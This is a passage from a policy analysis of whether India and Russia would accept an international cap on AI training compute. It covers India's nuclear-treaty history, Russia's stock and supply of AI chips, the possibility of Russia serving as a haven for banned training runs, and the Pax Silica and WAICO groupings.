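The Indian government is funding domestic processors and AI accelerators based on RISC-V, an open chip design standard, through its supercomputing programme, but a ministry statement of March 2026 gave no timetable for them (TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*). By August the government had approved 12 semiconductor projects, three of which had begun commercial production.

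India's most important chip project is Tata Electronics' ₹91,526 crore factory in Gujarat, which will use 110- to 28-nanometre processes to make chips suited to cars and appliances. TSMC started selling 28-nanometre chips in 2011 and took about nine years to reach the process generation used to make the H100, with a far more experienced workforce and unrestricted access to the best machines. An Indian factory is therefore unlikely to be able to make the equivalent of an H100 before the late 2030s.

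India could design a chip sooner and have TSMC make it. Many of the world's chip engineers work in India, and its A:5 status lets its designers qualify as authorised customers. But an Indian design made in Taiwan would still fall under American export controls, so it would save money without making India independent.

Rajagopalan takes a similar view in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*. She is an economist who runs the Indian programme at the Mercatus Center, an American research institute. She calls the country's models "promising but narrow" and says its semiconductor plans have weak foundations.

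### What India has said and signed about limits on AI

Indian officials have said little in public about a cap on training compute and talk mostly about access. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, said there that governing AI also meant giving everyone access to it, above all in the global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money are scarcest. In a release on the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the government similarly complained that in many countries AI infrastructure is "concentrated in the hands of a few corporations" (Press Information Bureau).

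The first summit, held in Britain in 2023, was about safety. The New Delhi meeting was called the AI Impact Summit, which showed how far the subject had moved. Singh said beforehand that it would cover almost every topic, including regulation, and would put the concerns of the global South first. Its closing declaration was voluntary and did not limit training. The only agreement India signed there with practical consequences for chips was the American-led Pax Silica declaration on supply chains.

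India's earlier record is fairly consistent:

- It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes its warning that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".
- In Seoul in 2024 it joined a ministerial statement in which governments agreed to work out at what point the risks of frontier AI become severe.
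- In Paris it signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain refused.
- It did not join the 2023 call to action on military AI that came out of a conference in The Hague.
- In December 2023 it was one of four countries, with Russia, Belarus and Mali, that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. India argued that the subject belonged in an existing expert group, where decisions need consensus.

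India has therefore signed general statements about catastrophic risk and avoided texts that might lead to limits on its armed forces. Every summit declaration was voluntary, so this record does not show whether India would accept a binding rule on civilian AI.

Indian analysts are sceptical of chip controls in general. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) argues, citing DeepSeek, that American controls failed to hold back Chinese AI and that restricting chips makes little strategic sense. The think tank also describes India as strong in applications and chip design but dependent on imported compute. That dependence gives India good reason to dislike any regime that withholds chips.

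### The nuclear precedent

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, let states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 keep their arsenals. It required all other members to give up nuclear weapons permanently and accept international inspection. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, so the treaty would have let India's main rival keep its weapons while barring India from having any. India had asked for a treaty that also bound the nuclear powers to disarm on a schedule. It called the result discriminatory and has never signed.

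In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to prevent a repeat. The group later refused reactors and fuel to any country outside the NPT that did not open all its nuclear sites to inspection. India kept its programme going with its own reactors and uranium, but by 2008 it was so short of fuel that its nuclear power stations ran at about half capacity.

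India also refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would have banned tests by every country, including the five recognised nuclear powers. India objected that those five had already learned what they needed from hundreds of tests, could go on improving their weapons by computer simulation, and had promised no date for disarmament. It tested five more devices in May 1998 and then announced a voluntary moratorium, which it has kept.

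The deal that ended India's isolation took three years to complete:

1. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that India would separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones, and that the United States would try to reopen nuclear trade.
2. In March 2006 India published its separation plan. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, on the civil list and kept the other eight off it, along with its fast breeder reactors. India alone would decide how to classify any reactor it built later.
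3. In August 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an agreement to inspect the listed sites.
4. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its rule for India, after India repeated its moratorium on testing.

India accepted permanent inspections at the listed sites and stricter controls on its own exports, but no limit on its weapons. Imported fuel for the civil reactors freed Indian uranium for the military ones, which was the critics' main objection. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and Washington refused.

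### A similar bargain for data centres

The closest parallel to a training cap is the 1996 nuclear test ban. Like the test ban, MIRI's draft treats every country alike on paper, but it would let American and Chinese companies keep the larger models they already have. India would very probably call that discriminatory, and could repeat its arguments from 1996. It would find a cap easier to accept if it also got access to those models.

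Inspections are another matter, because India has already agreed to them once. An AI agreement modelled on the nuclear deal might look like this:

| Nuclear deal | Data-centre equivalent |
|---|---|
| India chose which reactors to declare civil | India lists commercial data centres and leaves out military and government ones |
| An international agency inspects the listed sites | A neutral agency inspects them, with no American or Chinese officials |
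| India keeps a voluntary moratorium on tests | India pledges not to train above a threshold but signs no cap |
| Suppliers sell fuel and reactors to a state outside the treaty | Suppliers guarantee chips to a state outside the treaty |

The government would give up little by listing the commercial sites, since most of the chips belong to American companies or to Indian ones that want foreign customers. The neutral agency would matter a great deal to India, because Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another in a border clash in 2020 and China has blocked India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016. MIRI's November draft is close to the worst agreement India could be offered, since it puts Chinese inspectors inside data centres and gives India no vote.

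The government sites would probably stay off the list. In March 2026 the IT ministry told public bodies to keep their non-classified data on state-owned or sovereign cloud services, according to Tech Policy Press, so those machines will hold more of the data officials least want foreigners to see.

Other countries could accept an Indian exemption if the training threshold were high, but it would undermine a low threshold unless India's unlisted sites stayed very small. If the only unlisted machine were the one on order for Delhi, it would pose little threat under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a run of that size would take it more than seven years. A tenth of the Mission's pool, 4,500 chips, would take 21 months. The same chips would reach MIRI's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in six days.

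The exemption would also encourage imitation, as it did in Pakistan. Gulf governments that had admitted inspectors to every site would ask why India had not.

### Where the comparison fails

In the 2005 nuclear deal, Washington could offer India something it badly needed and could not buy, but India can already buy chips. To trade chips for inspections, suppliers would first have to cut India off or credibly threaten to, and the United States would be doing this to a country it has spent two decades building closer ties with. Frontier models and lower tariffs are better offers for now, because India does not have secure access to either.

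If a coalition cut off supplies, India could not hold out as it did after 1974. It had its own uranium and reactors then, but it imports its chips, and Sahdev (2026) estimates in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that a chip is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. If the Mission's 45,000 chips wore out evenly over eight years, half would be gone after four. The pressure to settle would come much sooner than it did over uranium, but India would still have several years to train a model above the limit, which is the harm a compute regime is supposed to prevent.

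Inspecting a reactor is also a more reliable safeguard than inspecting a data centre. Inspectors can weigh and seal the fuel that goes into a reactor, and they know roughly how much plutonium should come out. They have no similar way to check a listed data centre, so they would need records of how it was used, as they would in the Gulf. In India those records would mostly belong to foreign companies that never agreed to the deal.

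India also has much less military reason to train frontier models than it had to build nuclear weapons. It faced one nuclear-armed neighbour from 1964 and later a second, and it could not rely on another country's weapons for protection. By contrast, it can use foreign AI models or adapt published ones. Its government mostly wants cheap applications in Indian languages and a large business running models for others, and neither requires a training run of 10^26 FLOP. India is therefore more likely to accept a moderate cap than it ever was to accept the NPT.

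This could change if Indian leaders came to believe that frontier AI would decide wars, or if the restrictions of June 2026 became permanent and India could no longer rely on American models. They would then see India's own developers more as a strategic necessity, and a cap on what those developers could train would look much more like the treaty India refused in 1968.

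## Russia: what it could offer as a haven for unrestricted training

Unlike India, Russia is one of the five states the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers, and it has a veto in the UN Security Council. It has the weakest AI hardware of the swing actors, since the United States refuses to license advanced chips to it. Because Russia is hard to punish and already goes without American chips, it looks like a natural haven for banned training runs.

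No Russian official has publicly offered to host unrestricted training, and there is no public evidence that a foreign developer has asked for it. A Russian haven is hypothetical and would depend on how many chips Russia has, whether China would sell it more, and whether Moscow would gain more from hosting banned work than from joining the agreement.

### The chips Russia had before the war

Russia's best-known AI computers predate its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads the country's AI development, opened Christofari in 2019 and Christofari Neo in 2021. Yandex, the largest Russian internet company, opened three more in 2021. The fastest of them, Chervonenkis, was among the world's top 20 supercomputers that year but had fallen to 83rd by November 2025, according to CNews' *Сбербанк потратит полтриллиона рублей на новый суперкомпьютер*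 (2026), in Russian.

That ranking measures high-precision arithmetic for scientific work, and many AI clusters are not listed in it, so the number of chips is a better guide. The four machines from 2021 use Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. According to their published specifications, they have about 4,600 chips in total. Each is about a third as fast as an H100, so together they are equal to about 1,400 H100s.

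University machines are much smaller. HSE University, one of the country's leading research universities, expects to open a cluster of more than 360 petaflops by the end of 2026 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). The figure is high because it counts operations on very short, 4-bit numbers. By the American measure of processing performance, the cluster is equivalent to about 90 H100s.

### The servers that came through India

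The largest documented addition to Russia's AI compute since the invasion came from a drug company. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024), a Bloomberg investigation, uses trade records to show that Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August 2024. All 998 servers with available specifications contained H100s.

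The records don't give the number of chips, but this Dell model holds eight, which makes 7,984 confirmed H100s, or 8,888 if the other 113 servers had them too. The price supports this count, since The Decoder values the shipments at $300 million, or about $270,000 a server, and eight H100s alone cost about $250,000.

The servers went to two Russian trading companies, and the final owners have not come forward. The chips may be spread among dozens of banks, cloud companies and government bodies. The investigation covers only one exporter over five months, so it gives no national total.

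India considers the exports legal, according to The Decoder, although the servers are on American and European lists of restricted goods. A compute regime without India would therefore have trouble keeping chips out of Russia, even if India did not want to host banned training itself.

In March 2025 a vice-president of the state telecoms company Rostelecom said Russian data centres had about 10,000 graphics processors in total, according to www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025). The pre-war A100s and the servers from India would come to about 13,500 if all were installed. The vice-president may have missed some, or some may have been in storage or resold. A fair guess is that Russia has 10,000 to 15,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's AI compute, and about a ninth of what the UAE's G42 received approval for in a single day.

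### What 9,000 H100s could train

Suppose that someone gathered all the servers from India into one cluster and ran it at 40 per cent utilisation. It would perform

9,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10^18 operations a second.

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level of MIRI's proposed ban, would take a little over three days (278,000 seconds). A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or between ten and eleven months.

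The cluster would therefore seriously breach a low cap but would be too small to compete at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The same run would take the Russian cluster more than four years. A newer, gigawatt data centre full of GB300s could do about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, which would take 9,000 H100s about 50 years.

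A ten-month run is also impractical because chips fail during large runs. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) notes that without official support, a single breakdown can mean replacing the whole machine. Owners must either buy spare systems or accept losing part of their equipment.

The run would also displace other users. IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* reports that use of rented AI chips in Russia grew 507 per cent in a year. Most of this demand is for running models, while training the largest ones from scratch remains the hardest case, according to CNews' *Что происходит на российском рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). If the government gave its best chips to a foreign laboratory for most of a year, it would have to take them from Russian banks and ministries.

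### The supply since 2024

The number of AI servers reaching Russia without the manufacturers' consent has since fallen from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times have grown from two months to six, according to figures from the Russian company Kodik in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). A hardware vendor passed on the figures, and vendors gain when customers expect a shortage. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, quoted in LB.ua's *Розвідка* (2026), also says that deliveries have fallen from thousands of units to isolated ones. But Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the service's wording is close enough to Kodik's that both may rest on the same data.

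If "tens" of servers means 50 a year, Russia is gaining about 400 chips annually and would need 22 years to match the number that arrived in five months of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes an earlier plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. Russia now has enough chips for perhaps one of them.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Sberbank may spend at least 500 billion roubles, about $6.5 billion, on a third supercomputer, according to unnamed sources in Vedomosti's *Сбербанк планирует создать третий суперкомпьютер за 500 млрд рублей* (2026). If the bank spent half of that on servers at the 2024 price, it could buy about 96,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month. The bank has not confirmed the plan, and it has no obvious seller for that many chips.

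Russian companies are trying to rent chips in friendly countries, CNews reports. LB.ua puts their spending on foreign IT services in the second quarter of 2026 at 75 billion roubles, almost a third more than before. To serve as a haven, Russia would need spare computing power to offer foreigners, but its own firms have to look abroad for theirs.

Kazakhstan is the most likely place. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev promised to help Russian companies at Sberbank's AI conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026 (Bryanski, *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, Reuters). A month earlier Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, had announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server and 3.8 H100-equivalents per chip, the ratio for the GB300, the full order would give one Kazakh company about 9,100 H100-equivalents, as much AI compute as everything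 Bloomberg traced to Russia.

Under the American limit on remote access, Russian and other restricted customers could use only about 8 per cent of Freedom Holding's planned cluster without a licence. Sberbank is also under American financial sanctions, which would deter many suppliers whatever the chip rules allowed. But 8 per cent of the cluster could still complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks, so enforcing a cap at MIRI's level would also depend on how carefully Kazakhstan checked the cluster's tenants.

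### China as Russia's supplier

Russia can't make advanced AI chips itself. Its most advanced domestic project aims to produce 65-nanometre chips by 2030, which is about 25 years behind the leaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Sberbank bought 41.9 per cent of Element, the country's largest electronics producer, in January 2026, but Element makes components for defence and industry.

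China is the remaining possible supplier of chips. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in Beijing during President Vladimir Putin's visit in May 2026 that the bank hoped to run its GigaChat model on Chinese processors. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Sberbank would be competing for them with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth. The 950PR is designed mainly for running models, and Huawei did not expect to ship the training version before the last quarter of the year.

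Switching would be slow even if Russia had the chips, because Russian developers, like most others, write their software for Nvidia's CUDA programming platform. Veja's *Drones ucranianos atingem maior centro de dados da Rússia* (in Portuguese) lists this dependence among the obstacles.

Yet Russia has so little compute that even a small supply of Chinese chips would change its position. By Huawei's specification, a 950PR does about half as many operations a second as an H100, so 18,000 of them, or 2.4 per cent of the year's target, would match the computing power of all the Indian shipments. The table compares what Russia has with what it might get, assuming a single cluster at 40 per cent utilisation in each case.

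| Chips | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE University's new cluster | 90 | 10½ months | 88 years |
| The four supercomputers of 2021, linked | 1,400 | 3 weeks | nearly 6 years |
| Servers shipped through India in 2024 | 9,000 | 3 days | 10½ months |
| 5 per cent of Huawei's 2026 target (hypothetical) | 19,000 | 1½ days | 5 months |
| Half of Sberbank's reported budget spent on H100 servers (hypothetical) | 96,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |

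Beijing has shown no wish to part with chips while its own companies are short of them. It might find it easier to give up older ones once those companies have replaced them.

### Models, people and power

Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT are the leading Russian models. Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, which were six months behind American ones, and that a lack of computing power was the only reason. Veja cites another Sberbank estimate of up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders. Both estimates are Sberbank's judgments of its own products. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) is far more pessimistic and blames a political system in which a small circle holds power.

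Even if Russian models lagged only slightly behind the best ones, that would not prove that Russia can train large models itself, because some Russian models are built on Chinese ones. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that T-Bank, one of Russia's largest private banks, built its models on Alibaba's published Qwen models. T-Bank says this saves up to 90 per cent of the cost of training from scratch. If China agreed to stop publishing strong models, as Plan A would require of frontier developers, Russian companies would lose the models they build on as well as a possible source of chips.

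Russia has also lost specialists because of the war. In December 2022 the minister for digital development said that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, had left and not returned. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept more than a thousand employees outside the country. They include some of the people best qualified to build a large Russian cluster, but they now run Nebius, an AI cloud company that legally buys Nvidia's newest chips and builds clusters for Russia's competitors.

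Russia has strong young AI talent. Its team has won the most gold medals at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence three years running, its coach told Putin, according to *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России*, an article by the Russian news agency Regnum. The overall winner in 2026, a 17-year-old from St Petersburg, is an intern at Sberbank. Whether such people stay in Russia will matter more to Russian AI than their medals, and few of them are likely to have trained a model on thousands of chips.

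Russia has plenty of electricity in some places and too little in others. Moscow's data centres are about 95 per cent full, and large companies have reserved the remaining power until 2028. Putin told the November conference that shortages of electricity and grid connections were becoming a bottleneck, though he had earlier called Russia's energy reserves an advantage (Moskva 24's *Путин назвал дефицит электроэнергии "бутылочным горлышком" в развитии ИИ* (2026)). He wants data centres built next to power stations. Sberbank is building one with 3,000 racks, due in 2027, at Balakovo on the Volga, where a nuclear plant produces about 4 gigawatts. A cluster of 100,000 GB300s would need about 5 per cent of that, so a shortage of chips would limit a haven there long before a shortage of power.

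A cluster there would also be within reach of Ukrainian drones. In October 2026 they hit three Yandex data centres and then Balakovo. The sites had roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), and full repairs could take six months. Yandex permanently lost about 3 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data. This risk would matter to a foreign developer who needs to run a cluster for months without interruption.

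### Why Russia might act as a haven

The best argument that Russia could become a haven for unrestricted training is that the United States and Europe have already imposed most of the penalties they could threaten. They refuse to sell Russia chips, have frozen its central bank's reserves and have cut its main banks off from Western finance. Tougher measures exist, above all against the countries that buy its oil, but those would hurt the buyers too. A few more sanctions under a new agreement will do little to deter a government that has lived with them for years.

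Sanctions can also give Russia a reason to respect the limits. If a settlement in Ukraine brought sanctions relief within reach, the West could offer Russia more than it could offer India or Qatar, because it has so many sanctions to lift, and Russia would put that relief at risk by hosting banned training. Sanctions are therefore a strong reason to expect Russia to act as a haven during the war, and a weaker one if the war ends.

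Hosting would earn Russia little money at the present scale. If a foreign customer rented 9,000 H100s around the clock at $2.50 to $3 an hour, the world rate that India's IT minister quoted, Russia would earn around $200 million a year. Its federal budget takes in roughly $100 billion a year from oil and gas. Customers who could not legally train anywhere else might pay several times the normal rate, but the total would still be small.

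Talent and status might matter more to Russia. Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A laboratory where famous foreign researchers did work banned in the United States and China would suit an ambition to lead in AI better than seventh place in a ranking.

The remaining argument is military, since Russia could keep training larger models if it stayed outside a cap that stopped the United States and China from doing so. At MIRI's threshold, the chips from India could finish more than a hundred banned runs in a year. Russia would still have to catch up first, because American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained. If algorithms continued to improve threefold every year, then after about 18 months a Russian run of 10^26 FLOP would be as effective as Grok 4's, though a ban on research would slow that progress.

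Russia would gain real freedom by staying out of an agreement that capped training at 10^24 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^26, it could barely break the limit if it tried, so it would give up almost nothing by signing.

### Why it might not

Russia's dependence on China is the main reason to doubt that it would become a haven. Russian companies want Chinese chips and build on Chinese models, and China is the largest customer for Russian energy. Russia can disregard Western displeasure only while it has China's goodwill. If China had signed the agreement, Russia would be defying its most important partner as well as the United States by hosting unrestricted training.

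Russia would also share the danger, because an AI system that escaped control in Balakovo would be loose in Russian networks first. Putin does not speak of AI escaping control, but he told the November conference that incidents involving AI were rising seriously worldwide and that it could amplify people's mistakes and malice (Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026)). According to Regnum, he said that specialists had named October 2026 "black October" after a surge in cyberattacks that used AI. A leader who thinks of AI as a weapon for attackers may accept limits for security reasons even if he does not believe in a runaway superintelligence. He may equally conclude that he needs stronger models than the attackers have.

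Joining could bring Russia a status it wants if the agreement gave it a permanent council seat, as the second MIRI draft would. That would be a generous offer, because it would treat Russia as the world's third AI power, which it is nowhere near being. To become a haven, Russia would have to refuse the seat or give it up.

Moscow would also distrust foreign laboratories and supervise them closely, even if they had come to avoid supervision. Russian companies need permission from the security services to use data centres abroad, under a decree that Putin signed after the drone strikes. Officials this cautious about Russian data on foreign soil would be wary of foreign engineers inside a Russian computing centre. Putin has warned that foreign suppliers can switch off their products or secretly use them for their own ends, and that models trained on foreign values shape the thinking of Russian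 users.

### Who would come

Chinese companies are the obvious candidates to train in Russia, because they would know how to use Chinese chips and their staff could travel there easily. They have no reason to go as long as China allows large training runs. If China banned such runs, a developer would have to get its chips out of the country, and the government could still arrest its employees' relatives, seize its assets and close its business at home. Some individuals might try this, but a large company probably could not unless Beijing secretly approved. In that case the real problem would be that China was cheating and using Russia as the site.

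Western researchers would face even more obstacles. Many already find it hard to work with Russia because of the sanctions and the war, and a few Americans have spent long periods in Russian prisons in recent years. MIRI's draft would add the risk of arrest on returning home. Russia took in Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor who leaked secret documents in 2013, which shows that it will shelter a useful fugitive. But a training run needs many chips and a team with recent experience, and most of the researchers who could lead one would have better-paid work that is legal. The most likely recruits are those who believe strongly that AI development must not stop.

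The Russian state is the most plausible user of a Russian haven. It has the chips, needs nobody's permission, and wants what Putin calls its own fundamental models. Training them would violate the spirit of a compute regime without bringing in any foreign developers. "Haven" would then be a slightly misleading word for a non-party that trained its own systems. The programme would also be limited to the researchers who had stayed in Russia.

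### What Russia has said and signed

At the November conference, Putin said Russia must itself determine "the requirements for the safety, quality and behavior" of its AI models. He also rejected excessive prohibitions and said trying to block the technology obviously could not work. He was speaking about domestic rules and did not mention a training cap. Russia adopted its first law on AI only in late July 2026, according to IntelliNews.

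Putin is open to some international schemes. In May 2026 he and Xi signed a declaration backing China's proposal for a global AI governance body. Russia's official objection is to rules that the West writes and Russia has to follow.

Russia's record on military AI is clearer. It joined India in voting against the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it voted against another resolution on autonomous weapons and one on military AI in general, which passed by 159 votes to 2, with only North Korea also opposed. Russian diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Like India's diplomats, they prefer the expert group that decides by consensus, where Russia can block a text it dislikes.

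Its recent treatment of nuclear treaties bears more directly on a compute agreement:

- **New START**, signed with the United States in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty's end if the United States did the same. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.
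- **The nuclear test ban** of 1996 has Russia's signature, and Russia ratified it in 2000. In November 2023 it withdrew the ratification to put itself on a level with the United States, which never ratified. Russia says that it will not test first. After Trump spoke of resuming American tests in 2025, Putin told officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations.

In both cases Moscow insisted on equality with Washington and kept to the substance longer than the formalities. That has some value with nuclear weapons, because satellites can count missile silos and seismic stations can detect explosions. Computing has no equivalent form of remote monitoring. A cluster of 9,000 H100s draws roughly 9 megawatts, just under the size that satellites reliably find. Without inspectors, a Russian promise to respect a training threshold would be almost impossible to check.

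The war gives Russia an innocent reason to hide its data centres. After the October strikes, members of parliament proposed moving equipment underground, and a Rostelecom vice-president called for a kind of doomsday vault for data, according to Veja. Overhead images would not show whether a cluster had been put underground to protect it from Ukrainian drones or to hide it from inspectors.

Russia might also sign an agreement and cheat. The Soviet Union helped to create the 1972 ban on biological weapons, then ran a large secret programme to make them, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A covert training run of 10^24 FLOP would need fewer people and leave less evidence than that programme did. If Russia signed, other members would at least gain the right to ask for an inspection.

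### What could stop it

Russia's Security Council veto and the sanctions already in place against it weaken most of the non-military penalties MIRI proposes, and its nuclear weapons make attacking a Russian data centre very dangerous.

Ukraine's strikes complicate this a little. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, yet it hit Russia's largest data centre and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two were already at war, and neither side had treated data centres as off limits, since both had been attacking power stations and refineries for years. Russia would see a peacetime strike by the United States very differently, even if it used the same drones.

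The strikes also show that an attack achieves little. Most services were back within weeks, and Sberbank said its own had continued as normal. Sanctions on spare parts probably delayed recovery as much as the explosions did. *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească* (Stan 2026, in Romanian) reports that Putin responded by requiring each private data centre to reserve 10 per cent of its capacity for emergencies. Sabotage by a coalition would probably cause a delay of months, at high risk, and drive the chips further underground.

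Denying Russia chips costs far less and has already had a visible effect. If Russia received no more chips and a quarter of its 9,000 H100s failed each year, about 3,800 would be left after three years. Those would need more than two years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but could still finish one of 10^24 in about a week. An embargo would keep Russia away from today's frontier, but it would not make Russia comply with a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP within a few years.

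The embargo would hold only if China took part. American controls have closed most of the routes for Nvidia's chips, so the next large shipment to Russia would probably be Chinese. As a founding member, China would have good reasons to refuse. It shares a border of more than 4,000 kilometres with Russia, it would be bound by the same cap, and a dangerous system trained in Russia would threaten it as much as anyone. It could also enforce the refusal at a handful of factories.

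The risk is that China could make a small exception for Russia, letting it have a few thousand chips in return for cheaper gas or help with Taiwan, and describe them as machines for running banking software. To the other members this would look like ordinary trade between neighbours, and they would have to rely on customs records from two governments that publish less every year. To satisfy Washington, China would have to let inspectors follow its chips into Russian buildings, and Russia would have to agree to this too.

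## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization: two blocs competing for members

Russia partly formalised its dependence on China on 16 July 2026, when it became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China proposed and hosts in Shanghai. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which India, the UAE and Qatar have joined.

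Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization matter to a compute regime because the United States and China already use them to recruit other governments on AI, and because American officials have begun to treat membership of one as a reason to stay out of the other. Neither body limits how much compute anyone may use for training.

### What Pax Silica's members have agreed to

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs. The initiative covers semiconductors, critical minerals and energy, and aims to make allies less dependent on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

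Indian newspapers mostly presented Pax Silica as a semiconductor club, and some commentators expected its members to use it to control chokepoints in the supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment disagrees that it is a semiconductor club, noting that the State Department always described it as more about AI than chips.

Members sign declarations rather than a treaty. They promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government keeps its own export laws and decides how strictly to apply them. The declarations set no chip quota or training threshold and provide for no inspections.

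Pax Silica expanded at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. Jewish Insider counts nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten new countries. The European Commission signed for the whole EU the same day, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The EU includes the Netherlands, where the lithography company ASML is based, but the Dutch government still issues the export licences for ASML's machines.

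At the same summit, nearly three dozen governments signed a second declaration committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. This is the closest Pax Silica has come to a position on limits, and it leans against them. A signatory could still accept a cap on the very largest training runs as a narrow exception, but its domestic opponents would cite the declaration against it.

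### The November pledge

The United States and nine partners (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Britain) signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to the State Department text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor".

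The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration define sensitive technologies broadly, to include goods, software, materials, knowledge and the components used to make them. They are concerned with technology "whose theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give someone a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage over the signatories (quoted in The National, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

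Officials proposed five working groups, on policy frameworks, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI. The last is the most likely place for the partners to compare how they check data-centre customers or trace diverted chips. This would be a modest start, but it would bring Indian officials into the same discussion as the Emiratis and Qataris, who have accepted American security terms on their chips, as India never has.

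Signing the pledge did not give countries a general right to American chips. Four days after Singapore signed, the new export rule began to require licences for chips sent there. Qatar got its chip approval eight days after signing, but Saudi Arabia had received one for Humain before Pax Silica existed. Washington seems to decide chip exports case by case, with membership at most one consideration.

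### What WAICO's members have agreed to

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and Xi Jinping announced its creation a year later at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi presented it as a response to the call of the global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN secretary-general António Guterres attended and described WAICO as a natural development of an AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023.

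Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO has a founding agreement that governments ratify or accept under their own law. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the development of AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction".

The World AI Cooperation Organization's reported functions do not include limiting AI training. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a regional body for communications ministries in the former Soviet states, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work with one another, and supporting open-source AI. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, adds joint research, education and help in coordinating national strategies.

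Support for open-source AI would conflict with some proposed limits. Plan A would have frontier developers keep their model weights private, and MIRI's draft would stop most publication of research. Beijing may move toward less openness anyway. It promotes its open models to countries that cannot afford American ones, but it is also considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models, according to The Times of Central Asia.

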